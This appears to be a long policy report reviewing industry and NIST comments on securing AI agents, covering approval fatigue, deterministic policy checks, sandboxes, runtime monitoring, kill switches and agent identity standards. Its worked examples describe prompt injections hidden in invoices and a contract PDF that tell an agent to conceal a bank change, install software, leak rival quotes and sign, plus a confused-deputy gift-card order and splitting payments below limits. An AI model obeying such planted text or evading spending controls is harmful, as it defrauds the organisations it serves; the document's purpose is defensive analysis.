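Asking permission for every action works badly when an agent takes hundreds of them, because people start to click "approve" without reading. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. It concludes that oversight has "moved" rather than decreased. This is plausible for a programmer who notices the agent going in the wrong direction, but the user in the invoice example may see no reason to interrupt,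 because the hidden line tells the assistant not to mention the change of bank.

Amazon wants companies to reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as payments or changes to important data. It warns that otherwise people take the blame for decisions they had no time to consider. It suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent's record for a type of action stays good, the company can review those actions afterwards instead of approving them in advance. It may eventually stop reviewing them, though some limits would remain permanently.

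This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but a good record is weaker evidence that an agent will withstand attacks. An agent may handle 5,000 genuine invoices correctly and still pay the first one that contains a well-written prompt injection, and a backdoor would stay dormant until its trigger appeared. Amazon partly addresses this by recommending red-team exercises on agents already in use. A company would need to give those results at least as much weight as the record of routine work.

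### What they asked of government

Anthropic wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for agent failures and, more urgently, shared tests. Existing benchmarks mostly test a model by itself, against artificial attacks. A bank that wants to test its own agent has to commission a special engineering project, and it can't easily compare the result with anyone else's. Anthropic asks for reusable test environments that resemble real workplaces, and for NIST to collect and share good practices. It also says that CAISI's pre-release tests of several Claude models "materially improved what we ship", but it gives no details that would let the public judge how much.

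Anthropic opposes mandatory designs because the technology is changing quickly. It asks NIST to focus on evaluation and definitions for the model layer, where results carry over from one product to another, and to be wary of standards for individual products. It does accept, however, that regulators might include expectations about measurement in their rules "where appropriate".

Amazon and Microsoft asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than create a separate regime. Google also called for benchmarks specific to agents. The Frontier Model Forum asked for guidance on giving agents access to tools, how several agents should interact, and building evaluations. It also asked NIST to consider funding research on resistance to prompt injection, including attacks on highly realistic production environments.

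### Who is responsible and who benefits

Anthropic says that model developers have "work to do on robustness" and that deployers should restrict the agent's access, check its inputs and outputs, monitor it and keep logs. It says the amount of protection should depend on what the agent can reach. It also assigns tasks to toolmakers and to the operators of marketplaces that list tools. It advises users to try tools in a sandbox first if they come from outside Anthropic's own reviewed directory.

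Other respondents place more responsibility on agent builders. Google Cloud says that agent developers must align their agents' behaviour with what the user intends, and AWS expects the organisations that build and run agents to put controls around them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that unsafe configuration can turn a minor manipulation into a wider breach, which draws attention to whoever set up the system.

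In the invoice example, the model's developer would train the model to ignore the hidden line, the builder would provide a way to restrict payments to known suppliers, and the company would turn that restriction on. This division of work is reasonable, but it does not settle who bears the loss if all three steps are imperfect. Anthropic's argument that the environment determines the damage is correct as engineering, but it also moves much of the practical burden from the model's developer to the developer's customers.

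Customers can carry that burden only if they know how the model fails, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered question 3(c), on disclosure by upstream developers. The standard tests Anthropic wants would help, and its system cards already disclose a good deal. But customers would still need to hear about newly discovered weaknesses before the next round of tests, with some assurance that the developer will report them.

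Each company's advice also suits its business, though that does not make it wrong. This is clearest in Amazon's submission, where AWS lists products that implement its principles: Firecracker isolates agents, AgentCore Identity gives them credentials, and AgentCore Gateway controls their access to tools. Amazon and Microsoft would also benefit if NIST extended its existing controls, because their cloud services have already been through federal authorisation under them. A recommendation to combine fixed controls with AI-based ones would help Google sell Model Armor, its filter for hostile text, which is another of the defences that Nasr and colleagues beat.

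Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, and donated it to the Linux Foundation in 2025. In its comment, Anthropic cites MCP as evidence that industry-led bodies can set standards faster than traditional ones, and encourages CAISI to take an advisory role in such bodies. Open protocols make it easier for customers to change suppliers. They also help a company that lacks Google's or Microsoft's range of office software, because its model can work with other companies' software.

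The clearest commercial argument in Anthropic's filing is about web traffic. Anthropic wants agents to identify themselves to websites, but it objects to intermediaries that block or charge them by default, warning that this would give honest developers a reason to hide their agents. Although the filing names no company, the description fits Cloudflare, which also filed a comment and offers websites a way to charge AI crawlers. Anthropic would let individual website owners decide, but many of them hire an intermediary because they cannot manage automated traffic themselves.

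The Technology Policy Institute doubts that any one company could currently write NIST's guidance to suit itself, because the commenters sell so many different parts of an agent system. It worries more that once NIST chooses a design, every other firm would have to build to it. Using tests instead of prescribed designs, as Anthropic prefers, would reduce that danger, but the choice of test can also favour a supplier. For example, a benchmark made up of coding tasks would have made Claude Opus 4.6 look invulnerable.

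## Security firms and agent builders on limits outside the model

Companies that build agents on other firms' models often cannot change how those models behave. Several of them, along with companies that sell security software, told CAISI to focus on what happens between a model's request and the resulting action. Boston Consulting Group's comment made the same point. The Technology Policy Institute summarises that comment as a shift from what a model can write to what the system may do.

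Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and web-browsing agents, gave a detailed account of this approach. CrowdStrike, Elastic and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, and Cognition makes the programming agent Devin. Companies use Docusign's software to sign contracts and ServiceNow's to route office work, and both firms wrote as businesses that put agents into such processes.

### Why the last check should not be a model

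Perplexity (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, traces the problem to how a model receives text. The labels behind the instruction hierarchy are part of the same sequence as all other text, and nothing in the model's design stops a low-ranking passage from influencing the output. The problem is worse because models give extra weight to recent text and developers train them to be helpful and comply with the latest request.

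Perplexity doubts that anyone can separate commands from data in a language model as cleanly as in older software, because ordinary text steers the model. It considers one line of research promising, in which the model's internal representation of each word also records who supplied it. But it concludes that defences inside the model cannot be reliable on their own.

It therefore calls for at least one deterministic enforcement layer, meaning ordinary software outside the model that blocks forbidden actions "regardless of what the LLM produces". This software always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules. A sentence hidden in an email can change the model's request without changing the rules that the software applies to it.

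The Technology Policy Institute lists Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum as sharing this view, but their agreement is weaker than it looks. The Forum wants fixed controls combined with AI-based ones, as the previous section described. In its *Request for Information Response*, CrowdStrike (2026) recommends policies and "guardrails" but never says that fixed rules must enforce them. It also warns NIST that fixed technical requirements may quickly become obsolete. CrowdStrike filed two comments, so the institute may have been referring to the other one.

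### The $1 million renewal

The Technology Policy Institute reports that Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. In a more detailed hypothetical version, a company's $1 million-a-year software contract is about to end. The company's agent reads the contract and the supplier's emails, compares competing quotes, prepares the renewal and sends it for signature.

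This can go wrong without an attacker. The agent might notice the deadline and renew, although half the company's licences are unused.

Suppose a criminal has broken into the supplier's email account and sends the renewal terms as a PDF with a hidden passage. The passage contains instructions for the agent to install a "document viewer" from a link, email the rival quotations to an outside address, and sign today because the finance department has already approved the deal. The agent's model treats the whole passage as genuine.

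### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Under least privilege, the company limits the possible damage before the agent starts work by giving it a small set of tools, and credentials that open only certain records. The contract agent might be allowed to read this supplier's file and create a draft, but not to sign anything or email anyone outside the company. The hidden request to email the quotations would then fail because the agent has no tool for it.

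Some of these restrictions conflict with the agent's job. An agent that compares prices has to read the rival quotations, so the company can't hide them from it. If the agent also negotiates with the supplier, it needs outgoing email, perhaps only to addresses already on file. Since the criminal controls one of those addresses, a changed instruction could still make the agent send the quotations there.

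Perplexity warns that very detailed permissions are hard to write, check and maintain at scale. It suggests starting with role-based access control, a method that NIST researchers developed for human staff. An administrator defines what a "contracts clerk" may do and assigns the agent that role, instead of setting hundreds of permissions individually. Perplexity would combine this with a limit on accumulated risk. For instance, an agent that had opened an unfamiliar attachment and read three confidential quotations might lose permission to send email for the rest of the session. This is a proposal for research, and someone would still have to decide how much risk each action adds.

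Several agents working together can undo the benefit of narrow permissions. If the contract agent cannot sign, it may ask a second agent that can. Perplexity says current tools for building agents generally lack a full way to control such delegation. The technology trade association TechNet (2026) asks for strong separation between high-trust and low-trust actions, which would help if the signing agent accepted requests only from a person or from fixed software. Other commenters discussed agent credentials, which are used to prove who made a request.

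### A fixed check before each action

The deterministic layer examines the requests that the agent's permissions still allow. In the renewal example it could work like this:

1. The model asks to use the renewal tool and supplies the supplier's name, the price and the length of the contract.
2. The scaffold sends this request to a policy program instead of directly to the tool.
3. The program checks that the tool is on a list of permitted tools (an allowlist), that the supplier is on file, and that the price is a number below a set limit. It also counts how many renewals the agent has made that day.
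4. The program lets the request through, refuses it or holds it for a person.

If the limit is $50,000, the program holds the $1 million renewal. The PDF's claim that finance has approved the deal makes no difference because the program never reads the PDF. It checks for an approval in the finance department's own records, which the agent cannot edit.

Badly written rules leave gaps. An agent could split the renewal into 20 orders of $49,900, totaling $998,000, each of which would pass a limit on single transactions. Perplexity's list of useful rules includes rate limits on sensitive operations such as payments, but a cap on the total value committed to one supplier would address this problem more directly.

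A harder problem is that fixed rules cannot check intent. The program can confirm that the supplier is genuine and the price is below the limit, but not that the company still needs the software. If an attacker gets an agent to buy from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less, the purchase might satisfy every rule, but Perplexity counts it as a security failure.

This is the best argument for adding the "reasoning-based defenses" that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. A second model could compare the renewal with what the employee asked for and detect the unused licences. The second model can also be misled, particularly if it reads the same PDF. It would be safer if the second model could refuse a renewal or refer it to a person, but could never approve one that the fixed rules forbid.

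Checking an agent's actions also doesn't prevent harm from its failure to act. Many contracts renew automatically unless the customer gives notice by a certain date. The hidden passage could tell the agent to delay giving notice until that date has passed. The company would then owe another $1 million, even though the agent had not requested anything for the policy program to check. A calendar reminder that goes to a person and that the agent cannot cancel would solve this, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

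Perplexity also discusses CaMeL, a research design that applies fixed rules to the agent's whole plan. One model receives only the employee's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the PDF and extracts the price and other details. Ordinary software tracks which values came from the PDF and stops them from influencing sensitive operations. The hidden passage therefore cannot add a step such as "install this viewer", but it could still cause the second model to report the wrong price.

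CaMeL limits an agent's flexibility because designers have to specify in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate. This is manageable for contract renewals, which follow much the same course every year, but Perplexity considers it an open problem for agents that accept novel requests.

Perplexity's answer to CAISI's question about maturity ranks fixed rules and human confirmation as the most mature defences because companies already use them widely. It considers input screening and model training less mature. Wide use shows that companies can tolerate these controls, but Perplexity gives no figures on how often they fail.

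### Containers and virtual machines

The hidden passage also told the agent to install a program. A sandbox is an environment where the agent's programs can reach only certain files and network addresses. If the contract agent runs the "document viewer" in a sandbox that holds only the PDF and has no internet access, the program cannot search the company's servers or send anything out.

Builders commonly isolate agents in containers or virtual machines. A container separates a group of programs from others on the same computer, but all of them share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A malicious program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape its container and reach everything else on the machine.

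Cognition prefers virtual machines for this reason, according to the Technology Policy Institute. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, to reach the host. The hypervisor usually exposes less to attack than a full kernel does. This protection matters a great deal for programming agents like Cognition's, which constantly download and run code that nobody has checked, and it matters even more when several customers' agents share the same hardware.

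Virtual machines generally start more slowly than containers, and fewer fit on one server, because each has to start its own operating system and keep it in memory. This makes little difference to a builder whose agent works on a program for three hours, but a builder that creates a fresh environment for each of 100,000 short tasks a day will have slower responses and higher bills. Lightweight virtual machines such as Amazon's Firecracker reduce the gap by simulating only the few devices they need.

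A general rule that agents need virtual machines would be too broad, because an agent that only calls three well-tested tools runs no unfamiliar code and gains little from a second kernel. Perplexity is less strict than Cognition and recommends either a dedicated virtual machine or a container for agents that operate a computer's desktop.

Neither kind of sandbox stops the $1 million renewal, because the agent uses valid credentials to send it to the signature service through a connection the company deliberately opened.

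Moving a control outside the model protects it from attempts to persuade the model, but the software around an agent can still have ordinary bugs. Perplexity gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to a user's files and messaging accounts. One recorded vulnerability let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click, without involving the model. OpenClaw's plugins run inside its central program with that program's privileges, so a bad plugin starts with more access than it needs.

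### Watching the agent at work

Runtime monitoring looks for harmful behaviour that the other controls allowed. Monitoring software records what each agent reads, which tools it calls and where it sends data. It compares this activity with the agent's usual pattern and raises an alert or intervenes when something looks wrong.

CrowdStrike says companies often do not know what agents they have, because employees install them without telling the security team. It wants companies to find these agents, link each one to the person who created it, detect unusual behaviour and enforce policies across the organisation. Elastic proposed an "Agentic SOC", according to the Technology Policy Institute. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles a company's security alerts. Elastic's version would learn how agents normally behave, isolate suspicious ones and reverse their actions before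 the damage spreads.

In the renewal example, monitoring might flag an email to a new address or 20 orders in one afternoon. It is much less likely to flag one renewal with the usual supplier in the usual month. The software also has little history to learn from, because the renewal happens only once a year. If it flags every large renewal, it duplicates the fixed check and produces more false alarms.

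The policy program's refusals would be useful evidence of an attack. An agent that suddenly tries to install software and contact a stranger has probably read something hostile, even if both attempts fail. The Foundation for American Innovation wants CAISI to standardise near-miss reports, which would include such blocked attempts. It also argues that access restrictions leave some risk that only oversight during operation can address. Its support for monitoring carries some weight because it is a policy institute, not a security vendor.

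CrowdStrike argues that defenders need automation because attackers are fast. It reports that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond their first foothold in a network, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These figures come from its work on ordinary intrusions. They are a good reason to read alerts promptly, but they do not show how often attackers hijack agents or whether CrowdStrike's products would detect it.

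Automated responses can do harm. A false alarm that disables the contract agent on the last day for giving notice could cost the company $1 million. Some of the monitoring also relies on AI. Elastic's *Agentic SOCs* describes a product in which autonomous agents handle threats from the first data to the response, with a "human in the lead". An agent that investigates a hijacking may have to read the text that caused it and could be hijacked too, so such products also need fixed limits.

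CrowdStrike recommends "AI Detection and Response" tools, which it sells, and warns that companies without one could lack crucial visibility. A week after the comment period closed, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would build its protection into OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under set policies. This commercial interest does not make the advice wrong, but CrowdStrike gave CAISI no measurements of how well such tools detect hijacked agents.

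Some of the apparent agreement between vendors is also less independent than the number of filings suggests. The Technology Policy Institute lists Palo Alto Networks among the firms that favour least privilege, isolation and control during operation. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS*, the company's AI security product connects to ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which companies use to manage their agents. CAISI therefore heard from two commercial partners. Perplexity's examples of fixed rules are less tied to product sales, since an agent's builder can write an allowlist without buying a security product.

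### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

ServiceNow sells a way to stop an agent quickly. TechTarget reported that at a demonstration in April, ServiceNow's software alerted an administrator to a prompt injection and showed which systems it might affect. The software then disabled the agent and its tools, a step that can happen automatically or wait for a person's approval. Fortune (2026) described a similar demonstration of a "kill switch" that revoked an agent's permissions and traced what it had done in every system it had accessed. But a staged demonstration begins with an attack that the software has detected, so it doesn't show which attacks the software would miss.

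Revoking an agent's permissions prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. To reverse those, the company needs a copy of the affected data from before the agent acted, or a log that pairs each action with one that cancels it. Both take storage and planning. If other people have used the data since, restoring the old copy may erase their work.

The company can withdraw a draft renewal, but it cannot take back the rival quotations once the criminal has them. It also cannot cancel a signed contract by restoring a database, because the supplier has a copy too and may enforce it. The supplier might agree to cancel after learning that a criminal had used its email account. Otherwise, the company would have to go to court.

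Perplexity notes that an agent that restarts after a failure may repeat actions or act on outdated information. The contract agent could crash just after sending the renewal, restart, find no record of it and send a second one. Builders can prevent this by giving every renewal a unique number and having the signature service reject duplicates.

A company can also hold important actions for a day before they take effect, so that monitoring software can flag them and staff can object while cancelling is still easy. The delay matters little for a renewal due in three weeks but would be unworkable for an agent that answers customers in real time.

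### When to ask a person

Nobody can reliably reverse a signature, so the main protection has to come before it. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Docusign and ServiceNow both want humans to approve consequential actions, with more oversight as the stakes rise. The contract agent might prepare drafts alone and renew contracts worth up to $50,000, subject to later review. A manager would approve anything larger, and the finance department would also approve anything above $500,000.

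The policy program should decide which level applies. If the agent decides, an attacker can use the hidden passage to claim that this renewal is routine. The same weakness could affect one of Perplexity's research proposals, in which users set a risk tolerance and the agent asks for confirmation only when its risk estimate exceeds that tolerance. For a contract, the price and length of the commitment are better criteria than a model's estimate because ordinary software can read them from the request.

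Perplexity also warns that people may approve requests carelessly when they receive too many, though it offers no data. It suggests that agents could use a user's past approvals to learn when to ask. That would reduce interruptions, but if a manager has been approving requests carelessly, the agent could permanently stop asking about them. Perplexity also suggests a regular summary of what the agent has done, which would suit small renewals better than large ones because the manager would read it only after the agent had acted.

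The content of an approval request matters as much as how often the agent sends one. If the agent writes the request, it may repeat the false claim that finance has agreed. Ordinary software should show the manager the supplier, the price, last year's price and the number of licences in use, taken from the company's records. A manager who sees that half the licences are unused can stop the renewal, whether a criminal prompted it or the agent exceeded its instructions.

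The manager would still approve some bad contracts. The agent and the manager might both miss an unfavourable clause on page 31 of the PDF, or the manager might be approving the fortieth contract of the day. Companies signed bad contracts before they had agents, and no checkpoint will end that. But an agent can prepare far more contracts in a day, while the company still has the same number of managers to read them.

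Docusign had a commercial reason to want this balance right because it was preparing to release its own contract agents more widely in 2026. Customers are more likely to let an agent prepare a $1 million renewal if they know it can't complete one alone, but they will gain little from the agent if every $500 renewal also needs a signature.

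## Identity organisations and NIST's agent identity project

Spending limits and approval rules only work if the service that enforces them can tell who is making a request. CAISI barely raised this problem in its notice, but several organisations that specialise in digital identity did. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to one website with an account from another, discussed the problem at length in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

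### When an agent borrows a login

The foundation considers the most pressing threat to be the common habit of people giving their own passwords and other credentials to agents, rather than a new kind of attack.

Suppose an office manager, Dana, needs 12 monitors. The quickest way to have an agent buy them is to give it her password for the company's purchasing system. The system then records that Dana ordered them. If the agent reads a hostile product page and also orders $3,000 of gift cards, the system records that Dana bought those too. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether she stole from the company or someone hijacked her agent.

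The password also gives access to everything else Dana can reach, perhaps including contracts and staff records. To shut the agent out, the company has to change the password, which locks Dana out as well. Software that looks for stolen accounts learns how each person normally behaves, so it becomes less useful when a person and an agent share one account.

Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms let AI assistants read confidential deal documents under a partner's login, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The foundation gives no figures for how common this is. Avihay Nathan of Palo Alto Networks described the same problem in IT Brew's *Identity security comes for the agents* (2026). He said that if an agent without its own identity deletes a customer database, the log will show that its owner did it. His company sells identity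 software for agents, but the point is hard to dispute.

### A purchase with delegated authority

Delegation means giving an agent limited authority to act for someone who keeps her own credentials to herself. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, which people already use when they let one app read their calendar in another. With delegation, Dana's purchase could work like this:

1. The company registers the agent under its own name, gives it a cryptographic key and records Dana as the person responsible for it.
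2. Dana logs in to the company's authorisation server, without showing the agent her password, and approves an order for 12 monitors costing up to $4,000 from any of three suppliers.
3. The server issues a token, a digitally signed statement that names the agent, Dana, the permitted order, the system that may accept it and the time it expires.
4. The agent compares prices and sends the purchasing system an order for $3,780, together with the token.
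5. The purchasing system checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the order with the permission, and places it.
6. The log records that the agent placed the order on Dana's authority, and which permission covered it.

This token is scoped, meaning it covers only one kind of action at one service. It is also short-lived. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, but its members have found companies storing tokens that last four months. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so a four-month token is almost as useful to a thief as a password. If Dana's agent needs more time, it requests a new token, and the server checks that her permission is still valid.

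Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. If the agent starts behaving oddly, the company can disable it while Dana goes on working. But the purchasing system may accept the agent's token for a while longer, because it can check the token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. The foundation wants services to be able to check in real time whether a token is still valid. This slows each order and can halt purchasing if the server fails. Relying on expiry alone avoids both problems, but an agent that places one order a second could place 300 before a five-minute token expires.

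### The confused deputy

Suppose Dana's agent asks a second agent to search for prices. The second agent reads a malicious product page and reports that Dana also wants gift cards. The second agent has no authority to buy anything, but the first does. If the first agent orders the cards, the purchasing system receives the order from a genuine agent acting for a genuine employee. Amazon described this old problem, known as the confused deputy, to CAISI.

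The narrow token stops this order because it covers only monitors. The OpenID Foundation also wants permissions to be reduced each time one agent hands work to another, so the search agent would receive a token that only lets it read catalogues. Otherwise, an attacker who impersonates several agents could combine their permissions. The record also has to be preserved through each handover, because the last service in a chain of agents may otherwise be able to identify only the final agent and not Dana. The foundation says existing token formats do not represent such chains cleanly.

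Neither credentials nor fixed spending rules can establish whether a purchase is sensible. If the hostile page gets the agent to pay $330 each for monitors that another approved supplier sells for $250, the $3,960 order for 12 passes every check, although the log would at least show that the agent chose the monitor.

### What the identity filings propose

Okta, which sells login software, wants agents treated as "first-class digital identities", according to the Technology Policy Institute. Each agent would have its own account, owner and permissions, much as an employee does. In *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, Apostolu, an Okta marketing manager, adds that agencies must review these permissions and promptly remove any that an agent no longer needs. The OpenID Foundation agrees, and calls distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation. It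 also worries about agents keeping their access after they finish a task. A company may not notice that an agent has finished, as it usually would when an employee leaves.

An account in the company's own directory does little to help the monitor supplier, which needs to know whether an unfamiliar agent is genuine. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service based on them. With such a system, Dana's company could publish its agent's name and public key under its own web address, where the supplier could look them up. This would link the agent to the domain's owner but would not show that Dana had approved the order. A criminal could also register a similar-looking domain.

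Cloudflare's proposal is closer to supplying the missing approval. The Technology Policy Institute summarises it as cryptographic proof of an agent's permissions and of where data came from. The supplier would then need to decide whose proof to accept, which is the main subject of the OpenID Foundation's filing. The Foundation wants a "trust fabric", in which recognised authorities sign machine-readable descriptions of organisations, agents and tools. A service would reject an agent if it could not trace these signatures to an authority it trusts.

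The foundation points out that cable modems and the secure start-up of personal computers already use similar systems on hundreds of millions of devices. This is good evidence that signatures can work at that scale, but weaker evidence about agents. A modem runs the software its maker signed, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. A signature therefore proves who vouched for the agent, but not that the agent will carry out its task correctly.

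These proposals could work together because they cover different parts of the purchase. NIST's choice of whose version to recommend would matter commercially, and the foundation's example of a trust fabric is its own standard, OpenID Federation.

The Better Identity Coalition was more concerned with online shopping. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of the coalition's comment, retailers' existing systems try to block automated visitors and cannot recognise one that a customer has authorised. A shop may therefore turn away a customer's agent along with bots that buy up scarce goods for resale. The coalition wants standard ways to tie an agent to the person who authorised it without revealing that person's main credentials. It also wants records good enough to settle who is responsible when a purchase goes wrong. The OpenID Foundation suggests borrowing from payment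 card networks, which already have rules on liability.

The Cybersecurity Coalition, whose comment the center also summarised, was more cautious about new standards. It regards agents as an evolution of AI and wants NIST to build on existing work, concentrating on what is different about agents. In its view, the main difference is that an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, including its permissions, its connections and the routes it could take between systems. An identity system can supply some of that information, but someone still has to assess the overall risk.

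### Where SP 800-63 falls short

The Technology Policy Institute reports a consensus among the filings that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation explains that existing frameworks generally assume one person behind each session. When Dana's agent buys something for her, the purchasing system needs a rule for combining her permissions with the agent's. If the agent may spend $10,000 but Dana may spend only $4,000, it makes sense to apply the lower limit.

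Permissions are harder to set for an agent that several people share. The foundation gives the example of an agent that serves a chat channel whose 12 members have different permissions. If the agent may open only what all 12 can open, adding one intern could make it nearly useless. If it may open anything that any member can open, the intern can use it to read the finance director's files. The foundation would let each organisation choose between these rules, but says current frameworks have no way to express the choice.

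An agent may behave differently under the same name after a developer changes its model or instructions. The foundation thinks an agent's identity should include its instructions as well as its software. This would alert the purchasing system to a change, but a company that edits its instructions every week might have to approve the same permissions again each time.

### The NCCoE concept paper

NIST started its own identity project before the CAISI comment period ended. The project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for others to follow. It runs alongside NIST's wider AI Agent Standards Initiative.

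The NCCoE released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on 5 February and took comments by email until 2 April. It asked how to identify agents, check their credentials, limit their authority and keep reliable records. It also asked how to prevent prompt injection and reduce the damage when it succeeds. Booth and colleagues wrote that these questions "complement but are distinct from" CAISI's request.

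Some of the questions raise problems that better credentials cannot easily solve. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is whether a user is allowed to see information that an agent puts together from several sources, as in Anthropic's example of the inferred salaries.

Booth and colleagues limited the initial project to agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and programming agents, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project would therefore have covered Dana's side of the purchase but not the supplier's side, which most concerned the Better Identity Coalition.

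The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. SpruceID, an identity company, asked the NCCoE to compare OAuth with a design based on digital credentials like those in mobile driving licences, and to measure the costs of each. In *NIST and AI agents*, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) of the password company 1Password argued that agent identity is several problems, including how to enrol an agent and how to check its credentials later.

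### The warning against old habits

The project's first blog post, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), appeared on 27 August. In it, NIST called credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". The OpenID Foundation had told CAISI that a clear official statement on this would be the most valuable resource NIST could provide, because companies could use it to reject products that depend on shared passwords. A blog post has less authority than a formal guideline, but buyers can still quote it.

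NIST also warned against long-lived keys, broad permissions and agents that run under a user's local account. It was sceptical of relying on human approval. It compared agents that ask too often to criminals who have stolen a password and keep sending the victim login prompts until one is accepted. An agent that can ask its user questions may also ask for a password, which brings back the original problem.

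### The ten design tenets

NIST published its ten principles on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Harold Booth and three co-authors. The principles go beyond the concept paper's initial scope by covering consumers as well as organisations. Biometric Update condenses them into overlapping requirements, which would apply to Dana's purchase as follows.

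| Requirement | In Dana's purchase |
|---|---|
| A distinct, accountable identity | The agent has its own account and never uses Dana's password. |
| A link to whoever launched the agent | The order shows that the agent was working for Dana. |
| Minimal access | The agent can order monitors but not gift cards. |
| Temporary access | The permission ends with the purchase. |
| Revocable access | The company can disable the agent without locking Dana out. |
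| Human involvement when stakes rise | Dana's manager approves an unusually large order. |
| Permissions kept separate from the agent's decisions | The agent can ask for gift cards but cannot change the rules that forbid them. |
| Deterministic access decisions | The same order under the same rules always gets the same answer. |
| A tamper-evident record | The agent cannot alter the log, and anyone else's changes leave a trace. |

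NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together and adjust them to the risk. To stop a confused deputy, for example, a company needs delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions. If Dana's company had only delegation, its log would accurately record on whose authority the agent had bought the gift cards, but the purchase would not have been stopped. NIST's statement that "guardrails alone are insufficient" also supports Perplexity's request to CAISI for fixed rules outside the model.

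NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Its August post suggests where the gaps are:

- **Distinct identity.** Companies can use OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard that gives running software its own credentials. Consumer agents are harder because a shop does not control them and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO standards body is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.
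- **Delegation through several agents.** Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original permission along the chain and narrow it at each step, are still in development. The OpenID Foundation had identified the same gap.
- **Human involvement.** NIST says standards may not exist for deciding when and how an agent should ask a person.

Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens are available now. NIST also points to DPoP, which makes a stolen token much less useful by requiring its user to hold a matching key. Revocation is only partly addressed. The concept paper names a standard that could remove an agent's accounts from several systems, but participants at a NIST workshop in May still listed credential revocation among the areas that need attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

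### Whose comments shaped the tenets

Biometric Update attributes the tenets to comments on the concept paper and to NIST's engagement with stakeholders. NIST named the same two sources for the topics in its August post. Neither lists the CAISI docket as a source.

The similarities between the tenets and the CAISI filings are poor evidence that the filings influenced the tenets. NIST had already asked about delegation, least privilege and reliable logs in its concept paper, a month before the OpenID Foundation sent its comment to CAISI. The paper also named OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, three of the standards that the foundation later recommended. Much of this advice is also decades old. Some of the same people may have spoken to both parts of NIST, so the CAISI filings could have had an indirect effect, but NIST has not said that they did.

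### Demonstrations and the practice guide

The NCCoE plans to test the tenets in demonstrations for organisations and consumers. It will then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, with example designs, instructions for building them and lessons from the laboratory. A company could copy a working configuration from the guide instead of working out for itself what a principle such as "minimal access" requires.

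The consumer demonstrations will probably be more informative, because a shop has to deal with agents it has never seen and customers who will share a password if that is easier. In its own laboratory, the NCCoE can register every agent and choose every service, much as a well-run company can. NIST acknowledged in August that the secure method will also have to be the easy one, so a demonstration that needs a security engineer to set up each purchase would provide little evidence that a method works for consumers.

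## Trade associations and banks on voluntary guidance

While the identity companies proposed new systems, the trade associations mainly asked NIST for voluntary guidance that varies with the risk and extends existing NIST frameworks instead of creating a separate regime for agents. The Technology Policy Institute considers extending existing frameworks the most common position in the docket. Its index contains about 80 filings, a small selection given that more than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

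BSA represents business software companies, and TechNet represents technology executives. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) have many large technology companies as members, while ACT (the App Association) represents smaller developers. The American Bankers Association filed jointly with the Bank Policy Institute and BITS, the institute's technology division.

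### Which frameworks to extend

The associations agreed on building on existing guidance more than on which documents to use. The Technology Policy Institute lists ITI among the commenters that want agent-specific additions to NIST's existing frameworks, including the SP 800-53 control catalogue. TechNet instead named the AI Risk Management Framework and the draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. BSA (2026) summarised its position as "modernizing, but not replacing" traditional defences.

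ITI held this view before CAISI asked. *ITI proposes national AI strategy to define steps for adopting, integration* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that ITI was already pointing policymakers to existing frameworks for agents in November. In January, ITI commented on the draft Cyber AI Profile, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0*. ITI acknowledged CAISI's open request but wanted the profile to recognise that agents were becoming a common part of AI deployments.

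Extending existing frameworks makes practical sense. A company that already follows a NIST framework has staff who know it and auditors who can check compliance, and a second framework could contradict the first. Georgetown's CSET, which does not represent the industry, also favored this approach.

The associations' agreement with each other is weaker evidence, because their recommendations are so similar that they were probably not compiled separately. CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) and TechNet's filing both recommend the security principles of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and Inspect, the British government's open-source testing software. Both also call for a national privacy law, hardware that isolates sensitive computing, and federal purchasing from several vendors.

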